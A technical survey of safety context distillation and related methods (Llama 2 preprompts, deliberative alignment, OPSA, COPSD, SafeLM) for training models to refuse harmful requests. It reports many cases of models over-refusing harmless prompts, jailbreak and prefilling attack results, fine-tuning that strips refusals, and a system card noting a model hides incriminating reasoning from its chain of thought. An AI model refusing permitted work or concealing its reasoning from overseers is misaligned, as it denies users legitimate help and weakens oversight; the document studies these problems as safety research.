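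| Honeypot training | Relies on automated judges to pick out successful attacks | Can recognize a useless answer |
| TAR and BECON | Has the weights but a limited budget for fine-tuning | Trains for longer, rescales the weights or removes the refusal direction |
| Voting and differential privacy | Plants a limited number of training examples | Plants more examples than the guarantee covers |

The budget in the fourth row is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably assume that an attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, but their standard 500-step attack costs a tiny fraction of that.

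## Safety context distillation and its use in Llama 2

Anthropic introduced context distillation in 2021 as a general way to train a model to behave as if it had been given a prompt, even when the prompt is absent. In 2023, Meta adapted the method to handle harmful requests in its Llama 2 chat models.

### Matching the prompted model's probabilities

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) turned base models into assistants with a prompt alone. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations showed a refusal, yet the prompt made large models better at picking the less harmful of two answers. But it took up most of the models' 8,192-token context window, and processing it used extra compute and memory.

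Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would free that space, but its effect differs from that of including them in the prompt. Given a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the same list makes the model more likely to write such lists, but does not train it to begin with 64. Training on so little text can also damage the model's other abilities.

Askell and colleagues instead trained the model, without the prompt, to predict what the original model predicted with it:

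L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. It then averages these logarithms, giving more weight to tokens that the prompted model considers likely:

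D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ over tokens t of p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) )

Suppose an answer can begin with only two words, "Sorry" or "Sure". The numbers are invented.

| Model | "Sorry" | "Sure" | KL divergence from the prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the prompt | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Original, without the prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| After some training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| After overshooting | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

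The last row shows that the loss also rises if the model refuses more often than the prompted one.

To create the training data, the team placed the prompt before passages of ordinary text and ran its largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, on the combined text. Half of the passages came from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. At each position, the team stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens. It then fine-tuned models of every size to match those probabilities and the total probability of all other tokens, so nobody had to write or grade answers.

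The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the team's tests. They also produced about as little toxic text as the prompted models, and less than the original models. The comparison is a little unfair to the original models, because the team explicitly asked the prompted and distilled models to complete each sentence in a non-toxic way. In conversations, human raters preferred the prompted model's answers to the distilled model's about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit.

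For a chatbot, it makes sense to compare answers to requests. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the loss in this form, written here with s for the prompt, x for a request and y for an answer:

loss = average over x of D_KL( p₀(y | s, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

A developer can approximate this by having the prompted model write one answer and fine-tuning on it. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, point out that this wastes information. If the prompted model gives "Sorry" a probability of 60% and "Unfortunately" 35%, a written answer contains only one of them, so the training signal is noisier. They instead trained the model to match the prompted model's probabilities at each token, using 100 sampled tokens to save memory. Meta used the simpler method, which needs only the text of an answer.

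### Meta's safety preprompts

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe how Meta applied context distillation to adversarial requests. Annotators had written these requests to provoke unsafe answers, using tactics such as role play, false premises, misspellings and metaphors. A program added a safety instruction, or preprompt, before each request. The model answered, and Meta then fine-tuned it to give the same answer without the preprompt.

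Meta generated preprompts from templates, varying adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". In another preprompt, Meta told the model that the user's question "has been flagged as unsafe". The method needs no search for attacks and no human-written answers, so it takes far fewer resources than most adversarial training. Meta used it to quickly get reasonable answers to difficult requests, which RLHF could then improve.

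Annotators had also labeled each request with a risk category, so Meta could write more specific preprompts with an answer template for each category. For a request involving crime or fraud, the template told the model to:

- deal with any immediate danger, for example by directing the user to the police;
- refuse the request as written and explain that it breaks the rules;
- mention legal alternatives, if there are any;
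- invite the user to ask for something lawful instead.

The template for sexual or violent content instructed the model to offer support resources if the user appeared to be a victim of abuse. A template for misinformation instructed it to refute the false claim immediately and give evidence against it.

Meta scored the answers with its safety reward model, which predicts how safe human raters would consider an answer. A general preprompt raised the scores, and a preprompt with an answer template raised them further. However, a higher score doesn't mean the model followed the template. In one of Meta's examples, a user asked for a silly guide arguing that the moon landing was faked. The model refused and stated that the landing was real when given the general preprompt. When given the misinformation template, it discussed fact-checking without mentioning the moon.

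### Keeping an answer only if it scores higher

Touvron and colleagues found that distilling a safety preprompt on ordinary requests for help could make the model worse and cause more false refusals. The preprompt instructs the model to look for danger, so the model may treat a harmless question as dangerous. Meta therefore used the method only on adversarial requests.

Even there, a preprompt sometimes made a good answer worse. If the model had already handled a request well, the preprompt could push it toward general warnings that had little to do with the question. Meta's solution was to compare each new answer with the one the model gave without the preprompt:

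keep the new answer y_s only if R(x, y_s) > R(x, y₀)

Here R is the safety reward model's score, y_s is the answer generated with the preprompt, and y₀ is the answer generated without it. Two invented pairs of scores show how this works.

| Request | Score without the preprompt | Score with the preprompt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter threatening a neighbor | 0.15 | 0.80 | Keep the new answer |
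| Advice on a large credit card debt | 0.90 | 0.75 | Reject the new answer |

In the first case, the original model wrote the letter, so a refusal is an improvement. In the second, the original model gave sensible advice with a suitable warning, but with the preprompt it gave a lecture on financial responsibility. Training on the lecture would have made the model less useful but no safer.

The rule depends on the accuracy of the reward model. On Meta's safety comparisons, the reward model agreed with human raters 94.3% of the time when the raters considered one answer significantly better, but only 55.3% of the time when they saw almost no difference. It should therefore catch large mistakes, but its choice between two similar answers is close to random.

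The safety reward model also measures only safety, and Meta scored helpfulness with a separate model. In another experiment, Meta asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. A version trained on no safety data accepted, while a version trained on all of it declined and recommended respect for other people's tastes. The safety reward model gave the refusal 0.70 and the acceptance 0.58, while the helpfulness model gave the refusal 0.04 and the acceptance 0.84. Meta's rule of comparing safety scores would have kept the refusal. The rule is therefore not enough to protect ordinary requests, and Meta also had to exclude them from context distillation.

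### Vague answers and false refusals

Meta published examples of errors that distillation can cause. A user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. Without distillation, the model explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast, but the distilled model left out the cartoon and warned against stereotypes and name-calling. When another user asked, "Why do people think I like fried chicken?", the distilled model lectured them about assumptions based on race instead of suggesting reasons.

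Meta also measured how safety training data in general affected false refusals, so the results don't show how many distillation caused. It trained six versions of the model, each on about 900,000 examples of helpful behavior and between zero and roughly 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, false refusals on ordinary prompts rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight.

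The false refusal rate was much higher on a set of 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless. It rose from 15% to 27% on this set, or from about 32 prompts to 57. One prompt asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of candy, and the model warned the user about cocaine. Meta chose these prompts to be difficult, so few users would have a quarter of their requests refused. But the average helpfulness score stayed about the same throughout the experiment, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the increase in false refusals.

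Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, tested the largest Llama 2 chat model on 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, with and without its original system prompt, which told the model to be helpful and safe and to avoid various kinds of harmful content. They ran the same comparison on Mistral 7B, which its developer had deliberately released without moderation. A partial refusal is an answer that mixes refusing and complying.

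| Model | Harmless prompts refused, fully + partly | Harmful prompts refused, fully + partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, no safety prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, safety prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no safety prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |

Mistral's model refused most harmful requests only when given the prompt. For Llama 2, the prompt barely helped with these simple requests and doubled the refusals of harmless ones. Meta later stopped using the prompt by default, partly because of an early version of this study. Meta could do this because it had already trained the model to refuse, in part through distillation.

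Röttger and colleagues think the models react to individual words such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. An experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how distillation can teach a similar shortcut. They trained a model to perform a task when given the task's number. When the training data for each number contained only inputs typical of its task, the model largely ignored the numbers and inferred the task from the inputs. It scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one. Mixing the inputs across tasks lowered the score with a wrong number to 16%. Similarly, if the word "bomb" appears only in adversarial requests during training, a model may learn to refuse any request that contains it. As in adversarial training, adding harmless requests that contain the same words should help.

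The form of the safe answers also affects how often a model complies with harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 safety examples, each with a different kind of answer. The version trained on answers that only stated a refusal complied with 24% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 36% when the answers also gave a reason and 71% when they gave only the reason. All three versions complied with at most 3% of the harmful requests in two tests. Meta's template for crime asks for both a refusal and a reason, so leaving out the refusal might have led Llama 2 to comply with more harmless prompts.

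### What distillation achieved by itself

Because Llama 2 combined fine-tuning on safe answers, RLHF with a safety reward model, and context distillation, its overall robustness can't be credited to distillation alone. Touvron and colleagues report that testers trying to break the 7-billion-parameter model found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour at first and 0.45 after several rounds of improvement. Any of the three methods could have contributed to this drop. Meta's scores for distillation compare answers written with and without a preprompt, rather than finished models trained with and without distillation.

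*Aya Model* (2024) provides a cleaner test. Aya is an open-weight model that works in 101 languages, and its developers had given it no safety training. They instructed an early version of the model to check each request for harmful content and, if it found any, to explain that it doesn't engage with such requests. They collected its answers to 1,360 harmful prompts per language and added them, without the instruction, to the ordinary fine-tuning data, with a weight of 3% in the mixture.

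Human raters judged as harmful 89% to 90% of the original model's responses to harmful prompts in English, Arabic and Hindi, and 4% to 11% after distillation. Across all the languages tested, the distilled model gave harmful responses 5% of the time on average, compared with 12% for the early version with the instruction.

This is a large effect for such a simple method. However, the test prompts came from one of the two collections used for training, so they were very similar to the training prompts. The study also excluded expert jailbreaks. The result shows that distillation can teach a model to refuse plainly harmful requests, which is much easier than refusing requests that an attacker has disguised.

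The distilled model lost between 0.2 and 3.2 points on each of the general tests. When people compared answers to ordinary prompts, they preferred the original model 36% of the time and the distilled one 28%, and rated the rest equal. The researchers looked through the English and Turkish answers and found one arguable false refusal. These prompts weren't designed to look dangerous, so the check is weak evidence about borderline requests. The refusals tended to be repetitive and very apologetic, and the researchers suspect that adding so many similar answers to the training data caused some of the loss in ability.

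### What training adds to the prompt

A distilled model takes less compute to run because it no longer has to process the prompt. In one of Snell and colleagues' experiments, the distilled model processed 11.1 times fewer tokens than the prompted one.

Training also lets a developer choose where the safety instruction applies. A fixed system prompt affects every conversation, including harmless ones, while Meta could limit its preprompts to adversarial requests and discard any answers they made worse. A safety instruction in the prompt can also have side effects. Aya's developers found that theirs made the model about 19% more likely to write toxic text about racial and gender groups when completing open-ended sentences, apparently because the instruction listed words such as "racist" and "toxic". The distilled model had no such list in its prompt, and its toxicity was about the same as the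 original model's or slightly lower.

The preprompt can also include information that would be unavailable in normal use. Meta's answer templates, for example, depended on risk categories that annotators had assigned by hand. A live chatbot using the same templates would need another program to classify each request before the model answered it.

A prompt may also lose its influence as a conversation grows. Meta gave a model details such as a hobby in the first message and asked about them later. The model answered correctly every time on the second turn, but only 10% of the time on the fourth and never on the sixth. After training with Ghost Attention, a method related to context distillation, it answered correctly every time through the twentieth turn. Meta tested hobbies and public figures, so safety instructions may lose their influence at a different rate.

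For open-weight models, the most important difference is that a user can delete a system prompt in seconds, while removing trained behavior takes more work. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did remove nearly all of Llama 2's refusals with further fine-tuning, as described in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*.

### Why the prompted model sets the limit

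Distillation trains a model to copy the behavior of the prompted model, so the distilled model generally can't outperform it. Snell and colleagues compared the two on ten language tasks, scoring answers by their overlap with reference answers. The original model scored 43.4 with instructions and examples in its prompt and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, so training recovered about three quarters of the prompt's benefit.

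There are partial exceptions. A model that learns from several prompts can outperform the same model given any one of them. Meta's comparison of scores can improve on the preprompt by discarding its worst results. Aya did better than its teacher, but the teacher was an earlier version of the model, so the improvement may have come from Aya's other training.

Safety context distillation doesn't help with a jailbreak that works despite the preprompt. If a disguised request gets a harmful answer both with and without the preprompt, the developer has no safe answer to train on, and keeping the higher-scoring answer would only keep the less harmful one. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the developer supplies the refusal. Its search can also find new attacks as the model changes, whereas distillation covers only requests the developer has already collected.

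A better prompt can raise the limit. Meta's preprompts were a few sentences long, while some later methods distill longer written policies. Others train the model on answers it writes as it learns, as in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026).

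## Distilling written policies and training on the model's own answers

A developer can distill a full written safety policy into a model by much the same method Meta used for its preprompts. A policy can set out what the model may say on each subject in far more detail than a preprompt can.

### From a preprompt to a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models, including o1, in four stages.

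1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gave the model safety-related requests, with the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt. The model wrote a chain of thought that referred to the policy, then an answer. A reward model that could also read the policy filtered out poor examples.
3. OpenAI deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers.
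4. It then used reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

Stages 2 and 3 are safety context distillation with a longer prompt. The main difference is that the model learns to reproduce the reasoning as well as the answer. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model also learns what the policy contains. In RLHF, by contrast, a written policy may guide the people who rate answers, but the model never sees the text and has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI needed no human-written answers or reasoning for this training.

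In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked how to handle payments for a pornographic website so that the police couldn't trace them. The user wrote the request in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, worked out that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and concluded that it should refuse. It then refused in one sentence.

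OpenAI tested o1 on jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT benchmark and harmless requests from XSTest. In December 2024, it reported that o1 had a better combination of resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training. The ability to reason may itself help a model recognize a disguised harmful request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy.

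OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The card still describes reasoning as a way for models to follow the company's policies, but it attributes Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to new robustness training. It also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra's reasoning therefore gives developers weaker evidence of whether the model applied the policy than Sol's did.

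### Why fixed answers can harm reasoning

Many developers fine-tune a reasoning model on safe answers written by a larger one. SafeChain, for example, is a public collection of 40,000 prompts with reasoning and answers from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-0.6B on this collection. The model's average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming fell from 52% to 39%, a large safety tax, meaning a loss of capability caused by safety training.

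One cause is that the two models reason in different styles. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the stored answer:

loss = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If a smaller model trains on answers from a larger model that phrases each step differently, it has to change how it writes throughout the answer, even in steps unrelated to safety. ThinkSafe (Lee et al., 2026) avoids this by training the model on its own answers. The model writes them under a prompt to refuse harmful requests, a classifier discards any unsafe ones, and the model trains on the rest without the prompt.

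ThinkSafe still lowered reasoning scores by an average of 3.5 points across five models, compared with 4.5 for SafeChain. The researchers suspected that the remaining loss came from training on a fixed set of answers, even though the model had written them itself.

Researchers took 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful requests and, at each token, compared the model's probabilities with those of a copy given a safety prompt. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, and the gap shrank after the thirtieth. The gap was especially large for words such as "Sure" and "Here" and for formatting marks that often begin a structured answer.

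In a 1,000-token answer, the first ten tokens account for 1% of the terms in the fine-tuning loss, so most of the training is on text that comes after the answer has begun to comply or refuse. Refusals stored as training data also contain no harmful opening, so they don't train the model to stop once it has begun to comply.

### OPSA: grading every token

The team's alternative, OPSA, trains the model on answers it writes during training. It uses two copies of the same model, a student that learns and a frozen teacher.

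1. The student writes an answer to a request, without a safety prompt.
2. The teacher receives the request with a safety prompt, followed by the student's answer. At each position, it calculates the probabilities it would assign to the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes answers to the next requests.

The loss has one part for harmful requests and one for benign requests:

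loss = Σ over harmful x of E[ Σₜ D( p₀(· | c_h, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), p_θ(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]
+ Σ over benign x of E[ Σₜ D( p₀(· | c_b, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), p_θ(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here p₀ is the teacher, p_θ is the student, and E is an average over answers y that the student writes. The safety prompts are c_h for harmful requests and c_b for benign ones. D measures the difference between the two models' probabilities. In the main experiments, D is the average of the KL divergences in both directions.

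Suppose the next token can only be "Sorry" or "Sure". The teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.3. The KL divergence from teacher to student is:

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7) = 0.989 − 0.195 ≈ 0.79 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. In the other direction the divergence is 1.03 nats, so D is 0.91. If the student also gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, D would be zero and this token would contribute nothing to training. OPSA therefore concentrates training on the tokens where the safety prompt makes a difference, without anyone having to mark them in advance.

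If the student still begins with "Sure", the teacher scores the next token given that opening. The teacher may favor "but I can't help with that", so the student can learn to abandon an answer that has started badly.

The teacher's prompt for harmful requests includes the instruction "Your only allowed action is to refuse." It also forbids safer versions of the answer and academic discussion of the topic. The prompt for benign requests instructs the teacher to be helpful and forbids refusals and safety disclaimers. Labels in the training data determine which prompt the teacher receives, while the student must learn to identify harmful requests from the request alone.

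### Choosing the safety prompt

A weak safety prompt barely changes the teacher's probabilities, so it gives the student little to learn. The team compared prompts by their teacher flip rate:

flip rate = harmful requests answered unsafely without the prompt but safely with it ÷ all harmful requests

If a model gives unsafe answers to 60 of 100 harmful requests and a prompt makes 45 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 45%. The rate can't exceed 60% for that model, so it is better for comparing prompts than models. A developer can calculate the flip rate before any training.

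GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate prompts that varied in length, strictness and style. The team trained three small models with a mild, a stricter and a very strict prompt, using only 96 harmful requests. On Qwen3-0.6B, the mild prompt had a flip rate of 11%, and the trained model still gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench requests. The very strict prompt had a flip rate of 77.5% and reduced harmful answers to 5%. In all three models, a higher flip rate went with fewer harmful answers after training.

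In the team's own figures, false refusals rise sharply between the mild prompt and the very strict one, although the team reports no corresponding increase. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak collection after training with the mild prompt and 23.5% after training with the very strict one. The other two models showed the same pattern. Flip rate measures only what happens to harmful requests, so a developer who uses it to choose a prompt also needs to check how the model handles harmless requests.

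### What OPSA cost and what it gained

The main experiments used the 40,000 SafeChain prompts and five reasoning models, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from DeepSeek's R1-Distill family. Each table cell gives percentages for the original model, ThinkSafe and OPSA, in that order. Harmful answer rates are averages over three tests, false refusal rates over two, and reasoning scores over five.

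| Model | Harmful answers | False refusals | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

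Training with OPSA led to fewer harmful answers than training with ThinkSafe on four of the five models, and to fewer false refusals on four. But it raised false refusals on all five compared with the original models. Qwen3-1.7B went from refusing none of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts to refusing 21% of them.

The average reasoning score fell by only 0.4 points across the five models because gains in programming partly offset losses in mathematics. OPSA lowered the scores of all five models on both mathematics tests. The drop was usually small, but on MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-0.6B's score fell from 75.7% to 64.1%. Much of OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that each model tried only once, so chance may account for some of that advantage.

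These results don't prove that fixed answers caused the difference, because the two methods also differ in other ways that could have contributed. ThinkSafe learns only the tokens in each stored answer, while OPSA learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. OPSA also gives the teacher a special prompt for benign requests, which ThinkSafe lacks.

The choice of divergence matters too. On Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the mixture with only the divergence from teacher to student cut harmful answers from 15.4% to 11.8% but raised false refusals from 6.4% to 10.3%. Using only the opposite direction gave 13.6% and 8.5%. The mixture thus had more harmful answers and fewer false refusals than either direction alone, though one would expect it to fall between them. Each setting was run only once, so some of this may be noise.

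OPSA requires generating more text than ThinkSafe because the student writes new answers throughout training. Three passes over 40,000 prompts produce about 120,000 answers, many with long chains of thought. However, in tests on two small models, OPSA did better than ThinkSafe even with a tenth of the prompts.

The team also tried four kinds of jailbreak on 159 harmful requests and called them all adaptive, though only PAIR changes its prompts based on the model's answers. The table shows results for three of the attacks, again for the original model, ThinkSafe and OPSA. The last column counts an attack on a request as successful if any of a large set of human-written jailbreak templates worked.

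| Model | ASR, prefilling | ASR, PAIR | Requests broken by any human-written template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2 / 5.7 / 2.3 | 49.5 / 25.8 / 33.8 | 100 / 99.4 / 96.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 / 3.8 / 0 | 41.3 / 22.0 / 17.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 / 0.2 / 0 | 29.8 / 8.6 / 12.8 | 100 / 90.6 / 61.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2 / 14.3 / 3.6 | 48.8 / 34.8 / 25.8 | 100 / 100 / 96.9 |
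| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6 / 8.2 / 0.4 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 20.5 | 100 / 98.1 / 98.7 |

OPSA did best against prefilling, which fits the idea that it teaches a model to recover from a bad start. Against PAIR, it had no overall advantage over ThinkSafe. Both methods lowered the average attack success rate from the original models' 43% to 22%.

The last column shows that little protection remains against a user who keeps trying different templates. On Qwen3-8B with OPSA, the average human-written template succeeded 0.7% of the time, but at least one template worked for 62% of the requests.

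### When a policy makes every answer shorter

OPSA's main tests measure refusals and correct solutions, so they could miss a decline in the quality of other answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found such a decline when they distilled a constitution, a written set of safety principles, into Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text. In their first attempt, which worked much like OPSA, the student wrote answers and a copy of the student with the constitution in its prompt graded each token.

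The share of safe answers on VLSBench, a test of hazards involving images, rose from 68.6% to 99.5%, but the answers became short and repetitive. Judges found the trained model's answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time. For example, when asked about training circus elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why many people consider them abusive. The trained model refused, then briefly lectured on cruelty.

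Wen and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher, which gave shorter and more cautious answers when it had the constitution. Their loss used only the divergence from student to teacher, which heavily penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. If the constitution makes the teacher less likely to begin a detailed explanation, the student quickly learns to avoid explanations. Adding the divergence from teacher to student at positions where the teacher was uncertain preserved most of the helpfulness, but the VLSBench score fell back to 68.5%.

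They also give a geometric account. It describes an answer by its risk r and its expressiveness, as coordinates along two directions that need not be at right angles. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, then under simplifying assumptions:

change in expressiveness ≈ ρ / (1 − ρ²) × k × max(0, r − limit)

Here k is the strength of the constitution's effect. If ρ is zero, making an answer safer doesn't affect its expressiveness. If ρ is −0.5, the first factor is −0.5 ÷ 0.75 = −0.67, so safety training also makes the answer less expressive. The account depends on ρ being negative and predicts no change for an answer already within the limit. In a real model, however, training on risky requests can affect answers to harmless ones.

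The method they propose, COPSD, first fine-tunes the teacher to follow the constitution without becoming terse. Half of the training data is the original model's own answers to ordinary questions, with the constitution added to the prompt. The other half is safe answers from stronger models. The original model rewrites these in its own words, and the team samples them to match the model's usual answer length. This teacher then grades the student's answers as before. The table compares COPSD with the first attempt and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards whole answers for safety and helpfulness. A win rate is the share of comparisons won against the original model, so 50% means no change.

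| Qwen3-VL-4B | Original | First attempt | GRPO | COPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate for safety, BeaverTails-V | 50.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 77.8% |
| Win rate for helpfulness, BeaverTails-V | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.7% | 81.3% |
| Safe answers, VLSBench | 68.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Safe answers, VLGuard | 70.4% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.1% |

COPSD made the model much more helpful, though its safety gain on VLGuard was only about half that of the first attempt. It also preserved more reasoning ability than GRPO. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, the original model scored 74.8%, the COPSD model 72.7% and the GRPO model 57.3%. The main stage of training took about 26 hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

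When the teacher was trained without the original model's own answers, the student was about as safe, but its MathVista score fell to 64.6%. This supports the idea that training on unfamiliar text contributes to the safety tax, even when only the teacher trains on that text directly.

### Borrowing safety from another model

The teacher need not be a copy of the student. Shang and colleagues used SafeLM, whose safety comes from rewritten pretraining data, to teach ordinary models that are better at general tasks. The student continued prompts from SafeLM's pretraining data in its own words, and SafeLM graded each token. The loss also included good answers to ordinary instructions:

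loss = 0.7 × average of Σₜ KL(student ‖ SafeLM) + 0.3 × ordinary loss on good answers

They then fine-tuned each model on grade-school mathematics to see whether its refusals would last. The table shows the average ASR on four sets of harmful requests before and after that fine-tuning. All the student models started as SmolLM2.

| Safety training | ASR before | ASR after | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
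| Ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 |
| SafeLM as teacher, grading its own text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 |
| Ordinary safety-trained teacher, grading the student's text | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 |
| SafeLM as teacher, grading the student's text | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 |
| SafeLM itself | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 |

The benefit lasted only when SafeLM was the teacher and the student trained on its own text. This is better evidence for on-policy training than the comparison between OPSA and ThinkSafe, because the student learned from SafeLM's full probabilities whether the text was its own or SafeLM's. But Shang and colleagues also changed the direction of the KL divergence between the two runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text. They suggest that SafeLM's text rarely becomes harmful, so a student trained on it doesn't learn how to respond when its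 own answers do.

The best student averaged 48.2% on four general tests, about the same as SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training and far above SafeLM itself. So a model can be a useful safety teacher even if it does poorly on most other tasks.

Teaching a model from another family is harder because the two models may split text into different tokens. For example, SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium". Comparing the models token by token would match up the wrong pieces of text. Shang and colleagues instead grouped tokens that cover the same letters and compared the groups. After mathematics fine-tuning, the ASR of Llama 3.2 3B was 11.6% with this method and 18.7% with ordinary safety training. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%.

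The protection is much weaker against deliberate attacks. When 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, SmolLM2's ASR on a separate test was 51% with SafeLM as its teacher and 57% with ordinary safety training. At 20% or more, the two methods did about equally well. SafeLM itself had an ASR of only 23% at that point, so SmolLM2 had acquired only part of its teacher's robustness.

Shang and colleagues also used a model from *Deep Ignorance* to teach Zephyr 7B to withhold knowledge of dangerous biology. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the student's score on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio from 31.3% to 32.0%, while a model trained with the unlearning method RMU rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. However, the student lost more general ability than the RMU model. The mathematics fine-tuning was also far milder than the 10,000 steps on biology papers in *Deep Ignorance*.

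### Does a prompted teacher limit its student?

Shang and colleagues argue that a student model can't become safer than the prompted copy that teaches it. Ordinary context distillation has much the same limit.

ROPD, a repair method from *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar limit with a different kind of teacher. It starts with models that an attacker has fine-tuned both to answer harmful requests and to perform a useful task, such as writing database queries. The original safe model is the teacher for harmful requests, and the compromised model is the teacher for the useful task. Despite the paper's title, the method averages its loss over stored examples instead of the student's own answers.

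The repaired Llama 2 7B models kept most or all of the skill and became about as safe as the original, but no safer. In Llama's usual chat format, the attack success rate was 1.7% for the original and 2.1% to 2.4% for the repaired models. In a minimal format without the chat markers, it was 18.6% for the original and 19.3% to 28.3% for the repaired models.

Other studies report students that outperform their teachers. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled system prompts for answering medical questions and for detecting hateful text. In all six tabulated comparisons, the student did better without the prompt than the original model did with it, by 4 to 14 points. But students trained on the teacher's fixed answers also beat the prompted model every time, so on-policy training can't be the whole explanation. Classifying text also differs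 from refusing a harmful request because every question has a correct answer, and a student that learns the teacher's usual judgment may avoid some of its occasional mistakes.

On-policy training may have a clearer advantage in preserving other abilities. When Ye and colleagues distilled notes on how to play a simple game into Qwen3-1.7B, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 67.3% to 65.1% after training on fixed answers, but only to 67.1% after training on its own answers.

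Wen and colleagues also say that their student surpassed its teacher, but they tested the teacher without the constitution that it had in its prompt during training. The student may have learned to behave as the teacher does with the constitution, which would explain why it beat the teacher without it.

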